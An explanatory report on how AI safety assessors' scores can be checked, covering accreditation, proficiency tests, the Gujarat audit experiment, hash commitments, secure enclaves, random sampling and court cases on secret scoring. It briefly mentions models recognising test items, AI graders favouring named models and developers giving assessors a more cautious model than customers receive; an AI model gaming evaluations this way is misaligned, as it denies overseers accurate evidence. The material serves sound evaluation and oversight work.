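4. Afterwards, they give the auditors feedback without the client present. Their report covers any significant problems that the auditors missed.

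A client that refuses without a good reason to let the accreditor watch can lose its accredited certificate. It can't avoid this by switching certifiers.

An accreditor could watch an AI assessor in the same way, without anyone having to publish the 200 harmful requests. It could read the requests, check how the grader marked the answers, and confirm that the assessor used the aggregation rule it had chosen in advance.

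The main weakness of witnessing is that the certifier knows which audit the accreditor will watch. The Forum doesn't expect certifiers to change the team, plan or length of an audit because of the visit, and makes them justify any change. Auditors may still work more carefully when someone is watching. The observers also take no measurements of their own, so they may miss a wrong reading.

### Measuring the same sample

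Comparison tests, which laboratories call proficiency tests, check the measurements directly. An organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. For example, suppose a water sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, and the organiser considers a standard deviation of 0.5 acceptable. A laboratory that reports 11.7 gets a score of

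*z* = (11.7 − 10.0) / 0.5 = 3.4.

Organisers commonly accept scores between −2 and 2, and expect a laboratory to investigate if its score is above 3 or below −3. The organiser can judge the result without knowing every detail of the laboratory's method.

For AI, the organiser could send several assessors the same 1,000 recorded answers, which an expert panel had already marked. It should compare individual marks as well as totals, because an assessor that missed 20 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 20 safe ones would still get the right total. This would help check graders, which can disagree widely about the same answers, without revealing any assessor's test items.

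It would not check whether those items were any good. To check that, the organiser would need to send the assessors a model whose behaviour it already knew, such as one it had altered to help with fraud. If an assessor gave this model a high score for refusing fraud requests, the assessor's method would have a flaw.

Comparison tests can miss errors too. Laboratories often know when they are taking part in one and may take more care than usual. If the organiser uses the participants' average as the reference value, the test can't detect a mistake they all make.

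### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides strong evidence that supervision and pay affect what auditors report. Since 1996, the state has required its most polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The auditors already had to follow rules much like those for accredited certifiers. Each team of four needed qualifications in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported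 paying an average of about 24,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, which made four changes:

- **Assignment:** The researchers randomly chose each plant's auditor.
- **Payment:** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, initially 45,000 rupees per plant.
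- **Rechecks:** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also rechecked some plants that had stayed in the old system, without telling their auditors that this might happen.

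| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter), but the rechecks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

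Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement seems to come from better incentives and not just better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes reinforced one another. Without rechecks, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor. If plants had still chosen their own auditors, auditors known for leniency would have kept winning business.

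Rechecking one reading in five can be enough to catch an auditor who repeatedly invents them. If the rechecks are chosen independently, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being rechecked at one or more of them. An accreditor could similarly rerun a random fifth of an AI assessor's tests, but it would need access to the same model version and would have to allow for normal variation between runs.

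The comparison with AI is limited because the experiment covered one industry's audits in one state, where fabrication was common, and nobody has shown that AI safety assessors make up results in this way. But the old system's requirements for degrees, recertification and rotation were not enough to produce honest reports.

### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used industrial silicone in breast implants. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

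EU law required PIP to have its quality system approved by a notified body, a certifier designated by a government, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

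Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the unapproved silicone. PIP's founder told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They were allowed to do these things, and had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. But a certifier that investigates only after seeing such evidence may never see any, especially if a dishonest client controls what it is shown.

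French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector* (Yeo, 2015) reports that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed a 2013 judgment against the company and dismissed claims from foreign distributors and more than 3,000 other people. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* emphasises that another appeal court, in Versailles, cleared the company in January 2021 and said it couldn't be blamed for not making unannounced visits. In May 2021, however, the Paris appeal court found it negligent.

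A supervisor that only read TÜV Rheinland's files might not have objected either, because it would have found a record of regular visits and the rules didn't generally require anything more. Mezher (2017) reports in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case heavily influenced the EU's later revision of its medical device rules. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products.

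An AI certifier could make the same mistake if it read a developer's policies and interviewed its staff but never tested the model that customers use. To avoid this, it could open an ordinary customer account and run some of its tests without warning the developer. It could also compare the developer's records of released model versions with the developer's statements, much as an inspector might have compared PIP's invoices with its approved materials.

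### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of their AI systems, audit themselves and correct problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

According to ISO, a certificate for any management system shows that the system meets the standard's requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into practice effectively. The certificate doesn't guarantee full compliance, because auditors look only at samples.

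The organisation sets many of those objectives itself. Suppose one developer requires its chatbots to score 95 on the harmful-request test and another requires only 80. If both follow their procedures and meet their targets, both could hold valid certificates. A buyer learns from the certificate that someone at each company is responsible for managing AI risks and follows a documented process, but not how often the chatbot gives unsafe answers or whether the company used a good test. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products.

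Certifying that a model is safe would require agreed criteria, which the field doesn't have yet. The UK government says technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what standards AI systems and their assessors should meet. Standards do exist for parts of the problem, such as performance testing, risk assessment and cybersecurity. BSI, for example, uses ISO/IEC 24027 to choose methods for measuring bias. But assessors can share a way to measure bias without agreeing on how much is acceptable. AIUC-1 likewise sets no maximum failure rates, and MLCommons set AILuminate's grade boundaries itself.

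Accreditation for AI is also at an early stage. In September 2025, the UK government said that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications for individuals' AI assurance skills. UKAS was then running a pilot to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, published that year, sets extra requirements for those certifiers.

### Proposals for supervising AI assessors

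Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far an auditor has verified a developer's claims. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on information from the company and examines the whole organisation, whereas lower-level audits mainly assess a particular system.

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for developers of the most capable models.
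- **AAL-2** requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company's risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings.

This scale would have made PIP's certificate easier to interpret, because readers would have known how heavily TÜV Rheinland relied on what PIP showed it. But an assurance level is not a safety grade, since an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a model is dangerous. The levels mainly describe how much of the developer's information the auditor can see, so it would help to report separately who has inspected the auditor's own method.

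Brundage and colleagues would therefore supervise the auditors as well. They propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want developers, insurers and others to pay for independent checks of audit quality and publish the results.

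The UK government considered three ways to improve assessors' work: certifying individual professionals, certifying assessment processes and accrediting firms. It chose to start with the professionals because it thinks the market isn't mature enough to benefit fully from the other two. A consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need, and could later create a professional certificate or register. Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, partly because the available courses have little practical use.

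Qualifications should help prevent honest mistakes, such as choosing a poor grader or misreading an experiment, but they do less about conflicts of interest. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees, and many still filed false reports when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) addresses these conflicts more directly by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each audit. Like Koivula and Tlaie's common fund, the clearinghouse would stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors, but it would also formally accredit AI auditors.

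The clearinghouse would assign and pay auditors much as the Gujarat experiment did. But that experiment also included unannounced rechecks, so its results don't show that assignment and central payment would work without them. Voluntary fees are another weakness, because a developer that expects a bad result could stay out. In Gujarat, plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure, and roughly 30% still didn't submit one in a given year. Some lawmakers would go further and have governments license assessors.

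### The risk of fixing weak tests in place

Agreeing on standards before anyone knows which tests work could make AI assessment worse. The UK government warns that certifying assessment processes now might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. It adds that certification is static, which would make it harder for firms to update their methods. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost.

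If certification required a particular test, companies could game it and nobody would have much reason to improve it, as with a compulsory ESG rating method. An assessor with a better method might lose business because its results wouldn't count towards the certificate. Standards also tend to last much longer than AI tests. The current edition of ISO/IEC 17065 dates from 2012, while the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks by February 2026.

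This is a good argument against writing today's test items, graders or pass marks into a standard, but a much weaker one against rules for how assessors should behave. An accreditor can require an assessor to choose its aggregation rule in advance, report its grader's error rates, test the version customers use and accept unannounced rechecks. None of these rules depends on which test turns out to be best. Brundage and colleagues take a similar approach, in which auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods.

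They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model. A standard could similarly approve a test for 12 months and require new evidence that it still distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones before renewing the approval. Assessors would have to pay for that evidence, which a smaller firm might struggle to afford every year.

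## Ways to verify a score without publishing the test

An accreditor that reads an assessor's secret files has to trust that they are the ones used to produce the score, and the public has to trust the accreditor. Several techniques reduce the trust each needs without requiring the assessor to publish test items it is still using. Some use cryptography, and others need only a random sample.

### Sealing the test in advance

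Suppose the assessor in the harmful-request test wants to prove that it changed nothing after seeing the 1,000 answers. It can publish a commitment:

1. It puts the 200 requests, the marking rubric, the aggregation rule and the pass mark into one file, and adds a long random number called a salt.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters.
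3. It publishes the string before the test, somewhere that reliably records the date.
4. After the test, it releases the file and the salt. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the published string.

Changing one comma in the file would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same one. The salt prevents guessing. Without it, if the assessor hashed only its pass mark, a developer could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

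Until the assessor releases the file, the public knows only that the assessor committed to some file. If the assessor shows it to a reviewer in confidence before then, the reviewer can check it against the public string, so the assessor can't substitute a tidier version for the inspection.

A dishonest assessor could seal four files, each with a different aggregation rule, and later open only the one that gives a score of 97.5. To prevent this, the assessor has to announce a single commitment for each test in a place where readers would notice a second one. Even an honest commitment doesn't show that the requests never leaked, or that they were good requests to test with.

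*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, uses commitments for its 1,200 hidden items. One published hash fixes the numbers in the items, and others fix the wording and the grader. The software generates the hidden items from a secret key, so a new key can produce a replacement if the test leaks. This works well for calculations, where a program can vary the numbers, but writing 200 new and realistic requests for help with a crime would be harder to automate.

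Commitments take very little computing time or storage. In one implementation, a laptop computed separate commitments for 100,000 items in a fifth of a second, and the list of hashes took up about 67 bytes per item.

### Sealing the graders' marks

An assessor can also seal its marks. Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose this in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* for AI graders, which may mark an answer differently if they know which model wrote it. In their study, seven models marked three models' answers to 58 questions, once with the writer's name hidden and once with it shown. No model marked its own answers.

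Naming the model that wrote an answer made little difference to scores on factual questions. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT OSS 120B 1.56 points more when it was named. On questions about the rivalry over computer chips, GLM 5.1 gave 7 points more to the Indian model Sarvam M when it was named.

The evidence for this bias is thin. Pardasani and Singh's two main tables compare 36 pairs of grader and writer, and three of the differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about two. The larger effects come from smaller groups of questions, where large differences are more likely to arise by chance. Even readers who doubt the bias may still want proof that a "blind" test was blind.

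In their protocol, the grader marks an anonymous answer, then publishes a hash of the mark combined with a salt on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. The model that wrote the answer reveals its name only after the hash is published. The grader then publishes the mark and the salt, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hash.

Pardasani and Singh built a working pilot, but ran it on a local test blockchain, whose records nobody else would have reason to trust. The protocol shows that the grader fixed its mark before the name was officially announced, but not that the grader didn't know the name, since whoever ran the test could have passed it on privately. Pardasani and Singh also acknowledge that a model might recognise another model's style. Because they seal the marks, not the questions, an assessor could still choose convenient questions.

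### What each side wants to hide

Neither kind of commitment stops a developer from reading the test items when the assessor sends them to the developer's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this half of a "mutual privacy" problem. The developer wants to hide its model's weights (the trained parameters), which the assessor may need for a thorough test. The assessor wants to hide its items, but the developer may want to watch the test to check that the assessor stays within the agreed limits.

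Some developers offer not to keep the questions they receive, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that assessors may not be able to verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one.

Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that assessors should work in the open so that others can judge the quality of their tests. They find this compelling, but reply that a body could accredit assessors instead, or that secrecy could depend on how sensitive the test is. An assessor can also hide its test items from the developer and still show them to an independent reviewer, which weakens the objection.

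The other objection to hiding the test from the developer is that developers know their models best and can help the assessor. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the developer can share what it knows without seeing the test. The assessor might waste time rediscovering known problems, but they think this may be worth accepting to keep the assessor independent.

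Researchers have suggested three possible ways to verify a score without publishing the test: a neutral intermediary that sees everything, cryptographic software, and special hardware. Special hardware has since made the most practical progress.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so the owner of the machine can't read the data even while the computer is processing it. If a developer loads its model into an enclave and an assessor loads its test, the model can answer the questions without the developer seeing the test or the assessor seeing the model.

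Both sides first need to know what software the enclave is running, since a program inside it could copy the questions and send them out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how they can find out. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, from the lowest-level code to the test program, in a step called measurement. The chip then signs the hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, producing a signed report called an attestation. The assessor checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and confirms that the report is new.

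A hash means little to someone who doesn't know which program produced it, so the last step is a reproducible build, which lets anyone turn the public source code into a bit-for-bit identical program. An assessor can rebuild the software, hash it and compare the result with the attestation. The assessor can also leave this check to others, because one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

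Attestation shows which software is running, but *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) points out that the software may still contain flaws or backdoors. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in one enclave system, including eight that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which keeps some of the lowest-level code secret.

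### Signing the result

An enclave can prove where a score came from while keeping the model and the test secret. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed one that signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and publishes it in a public log. A reader can then confirm that this model got this score on this test, without seeing the model or the test. If the assessor later releases the test items, their hash should match the one in the log.

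A developer could have a cautious version of its model assessed and give customers another. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues' design would also have the developer serve customers from an enclave, and each answer would carry proof that it came from the model with the published score. Developers would have to change how they run their products. Some have begun to explore using enclaves for other reasons. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI is testing them to keep customers' prompts private.

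Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because its enclave used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

They also had to compress the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the version on the GPU. Strictly speaking, the signed score would apply only to the compressed version. Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, and Trask, Messing and colleagues put the overhead of these enclaves at less than 5%.

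People who don't want to trust a chip maker can use encryption alone, but it is much slower. The company Belfort has a model that works entirely on encrypted data, so its operator never sees the questions. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it runs Llama 3.1 8B at two tokens per second. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 300 tokens would take about 42 hours, and the most capable models are far larger. Encrypting the questions also doesn't by itself prove which model answered them.

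### The double-blind tests of Gemini

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and UK AISI on the first trial of GPU enclaves for this purpose, which involved no secret model or data. They ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and that only 71 seconds of that went to moving the data and computing the result.

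Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on August 27, 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with AILuminate prompts from MLCommons' reserve, which no model had ever processed. The steps were roughly these:

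1. One side starts an enclave on a rented GPU, and both sides check its attestation.
2. Google uploads the model and the code that runs it. The assessor uploads its prompts and its own code.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
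4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the assessors did not see the weights. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the test and names Google as one of its early supporters.

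Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI went ahead knowing that nobody outside Google could inspect all of that code or check it against the approved list.

Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public, but each build includes private signing keys, so a rebuilt copy wouldn't match. And the pilot relied on Google's own service to sign and verify the attestation report.

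These gaps matter more because Google ran the computers. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break them, but here the cloud company was also the party from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. AVERI got considerably more protection than it would have from a promise not to keep logs, but it still had to trust Google in several places. Using an enclave on another company's cloud, with an independent attestation service, would reduce how much AVERI has to trust Google, though Google would then have to send its model's weights to a competitor's data centre.

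The pilot also reveals little about Gemini's safety. Trask, Messing and colleagues report neither a score nor the number of prompts. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves, so the enclave provides no evidence about the marking. The model wasn't new, since Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of it to more than a year before the announcement.

The pilot mainly took people's time. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. The pilot used a single GPU, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for the largest models, which need many.

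### Checking a random sample

An enclave can show that the model really gave the 1,000 answers, but somebody still has to check the marks. A reviewer doesn't have to read them all. If a share *e* of the marks is wrong and the reviewer checks *m* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*m*.

If 2% of the answers are misgraded and a reviewer checks 150 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one misgraded answer is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. This formula treats each draw as independent. If the reviewer checks 150 different answers from a set of 1,000, the chance is slightly higher, at about 96%. At five minutes per answer, the check would take 12.5 hours.

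A reviewer who finds no marking errors in 150 answers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 answers, and below 0.1% about 3,000. If 2% of answers are marked wrongly, a reviewer who recognises only four in five wrong marks has a 91% chance of catching at least one in 150 answers.

Whether a 2% error rate is acceptable depends on how close the score is to the pass mark. The model scored 95.5 on the harmful-request test, with 45 unsafe answers, and the pass mark was 95. If the grader had wrongly passed six more unsafe answers, the true score would be 94.9 and the model should have failed. A random check of 150 answers would miss all six about 38% of the time. For a score this close, the reviewer should check far more answers, or concentrate on the borderline ones.

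A single error also doesn't prove that the test is bad. If the reviewer finds three errors in 150, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5.7%. The assessor and the reviewer should therefore agree in advance on how many errors would void the score.

A reviewer could check the test items the same way, by reading 50 of the 200 requests to see whether any are harmless or merely reword others.

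### Who draws the sample

The calculation fails if the assessor picks the sample, because it can leave out the items it is ashamed of. If the reviewer picks, outsiders have to trust that the two didn't arrange the choice between them. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a protocol called NoCherry that takes the choice away from both:

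1. The assessor hashes each item with its own salt, signs the list of hashes and registers it with several servers that different organisations run.
2. A randomness beacon, which is a network of computers that jointly publish a new random number every three seconds, provides the draw. As long as too few of the computers collude, nobody can predict or control the number.
3. The number that appears two rounds after the one current at signing determines which items the assessor has to open. Servers reject a list that arrives too late.
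4. The assessor reveals those items and their salts. Anyone who has them, along with the servers' signed receipts, can check that they are the right ones. A missing item should count as a failure.

Opening a random sample of a test's items catches widespread faults but mostly misses rare ones. If 100 of 1,000 items are opened, the sample would include at least one of 50 flawed items more than 99% of the time. The chance falls to 65% with ten flawed items and 10% with one.

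An assessor could cheat by registering the same items five times in different orders, waiting for all five draws, and showing only the most flattering. With ten flawed items, its chance of being caught would fall from 65% to about 12%. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the reviewer and the assessor agree beforehand on a name for the audit and on the servers that must confirm it. A server that follows the protocol accepts only one list per name. After the draw, the reviewer checks directly with the servers which lists they hold, so the assessor can't abandon a bad draw and blame a technical fault. But a real fault at one server can ruin an honest assessor's audit.

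The protocol needs only one of the required servers to be honest. It can't show that the list was complete, so an assessor could leave out its worst items and still use them in the test. Sealing the models' answers together with the items would make this harder. Karamuk and colleagues plan to do so in a video benchmark that several institutions will run, but so far they have tested the protocol only on local servers.

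Once the assessor reveals an item to the public, it can no longer use that item in a secret test. If the items are dangerous, the assessor could reveal them only to a cleared reviewer, and the public could still check that they were chosen at random.

### Releasing some of the items

An assessor can release items once it has stopped using them. Outsiders can then look for mistakes, regrade the old answers and rerun the test on any old model that is still available. If the assessor sealed the items beforehand, outsiders can also confirm that it used these items. For a test like *MedPhysBench*, publishing an old key might be enough, since anyone could use it to regenerate the old items.

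Suppose the assessor in the harmful-request test replaces 50 of its 200 requests each year and publishes the old ones. The other 150 let it compare one year's models with the next. The published requests are good evidence about the remaining ones only if the assessor retired them at random, since it might otherwise keep its weakest requests unpublished for years. The assessor could use a beacon for this random choice as well. The main drawback is that it has to write 50 good requests a year.

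Cruz and Aji would release everything after their sealed exam, but they intend the exam as an occasional addition to existing benchmarks, not as a test for every new model.

A public sample that matches the secret set lets readers learn about the secret items without waiting for old ones to be released. AILuminate's practice prompts are the best-known example. MLCommons divided one pool at random into practice and secret sets, so a reader who finds that 4 of 100 practice prompts are harmless can estimate that between 1% and 10% of the secret ones are too.

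That estimate depends on the division having been random, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust. An assessor could prove the division was random by sealing the whole pool first and then using a public randomness beacon to divide it. A public sample also shows developers the style of the secret items, which may help their models recognise the test.

### A second assessor

All these techniques check one assessor's test. A second assessor can instead test the same claim independently, with its own items.

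Agreement between two assessors is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will pass it 1% of the time. But if half of each assessor's wrong passes come from a shared flaw, such as using the same AI grader, and the rest are independent, both will pass it a little over 5% of the time.

The two assessors could use Pardasani and Singh's method and each publish a hash of its score before either reveals the number, so that neither can adjust its score to match the other's. This works only if they don't talk beforehand.

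AVERI and later Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context, so the two tests addressed different claims, and a good result on one wouldn't have confirmed the other.

Using a second assessor is the most expensive of these techniques. If a test costs $1 million to build, as in the earlier example, a separate one could cost another $1 million, compared with a couple of days' pay for a reviewer who samples the marks. A second assessor makes most sense for high-stakes claims, such as the claim that a model can't help a novice make a weapon.

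### Which checks the techniques support

Each technique makes at least one of the five checks on a score easier to carry out or to trust:

| Technique | Check it helps with | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Recomputing and rerunning, once the assessor opens it | That the items never leaked and that the assessor sealed only one version |
| Secure enclave | Rerunning, by fixing which model and test produced the result | The chip maker, the software and often the cloud company |
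| Random sample | Inspection | The reviewer's skill and honesty |
| Retired items | Recomputing and rerunning old scores | That the current items resemble the old ones |
| Matched public sample | Inspection, by anyone | That the assessor divided the pool at random |
| Second assessor | Independent test | That the two assessors don't share a mistake |

A commitment can help a little with the fifth check, comparison with outcomes. Before a model's release, an assessor can seal a forecast of how often it will give unsafe answers, so that the assessor can't revise the forecast once the real figures come in.

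None of these techniques shows that a test measures the risk. The imaginary assessor that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe could seal its rule, run the test in an enclave and let a reviewer check 150 marks at random, and the reviewer would find them all correct. A second assessor would probably get a different result, but readers would need to compare both definitions of "unsafe" to know which score to ignore.

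## Who may contest a score, and what the law makes assessors disclose

An assessor can seal its test in advance, let a reviewer check a sample of its marks and still publish a wrong score. To correct the score, someone must have enough information to show the error, and someone must have the power to change the result. Courts have faced this problem with secret methods for scoring defendants, teachers and DNA evidence, and lawmakers now face it with AI. Under most of the new AI rules, a regulator learns something about the assessor's method, but few of the rules give anyone else a way to challenge a score.

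### Who might object

| Who objects | Possible complaint | What they would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The grader marked safe answers as unsafe | Its model's marked answers and the rubric |
| A rival developer | The assessor tested a competitor on easier terms | The settings, number of tries and grader error rates for both models |
| A customer | The score doesn't cover the way it uses the model | The risk definition, the version tested and the aggregation rule |
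| A regulator | The assessor didn't follow its own method | Everything, in confidence |
| An injured person | The assessor missed a danger it should have caught | The items and records about that danger |

The developer has the simplest case. Suppose the assessor marks 51 of a model's 1,000 answers unsafe on the harmful-request test. The score is 94.9 and the pass mark is 95, so overturning one unsafe mark would turn the failure into a pass. The developer could try this without seeing the whole test if the assessor showed it the 51 answers, the requests behind them and the rubric. An assessor that wants to reuse the requests could show them to an arbitrator instead.

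Letting only the developer object would make scores too high, though. Suppose the grader wrongly marks ten safe answers as unsafe and ten unsafe answers as safe. The errors cancel out, so the score is right. The developer will challenge the ten marks that lowered its score and has no reason to mention the ten that raised it, so the corrected score ends up a point too high. Customers and regulators, who suffer from a false pass, therefore need a way to object too. If they have none, whoever hears the developer's challenge should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked safe.

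### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

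Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated the tool's weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the company had calculated it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the inputs, which came from his criminal record and his answers to questions, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

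Checking inputs catches only some errors. Suppose a program adds points for each previous arrest and labels anyone with five or more points high risk. A defendant with three arrests can confirm that the program has the right number of arrests, but not whether each should count for one point, which would make him low risk, or two, which would make him high risk.

The court required any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores to carry a written warning to judges, but it didn't order Northpointe to show the weights to anyone. The warning must state that the company keeps its weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it treats minority offenders fairly. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote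 separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Outsiders had more success checking scores against outcomes. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests. *SB 813* (2026), a California legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that ProPublica found the program rated Black people 77% more likely to reoffend than white people, after controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. Northpointe disputed the finding, arguing that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both sides could argue from the same data because ProPublica had published it, but neither the data nor the dispute revealed COMPAS's weights. This kind of check requires individual scores and outcomes, and for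 catastrophic AI risks the outcomes mostly don't exist.

### The Houston teachers' case

The Houston school district rated teachers partly with a formula owned by the software company SAS. The formula estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and the district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept the formula's code secret, so teachers couldn't recompute their scores, and their union sued.

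In 2017, a federal court let the teachers' central claim go to trial. It held that they might be able to show a violation of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a job. A score could be wrong because of a data-entry mistake or a bug, and a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert got much more access to the code than any individual teacher would have, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

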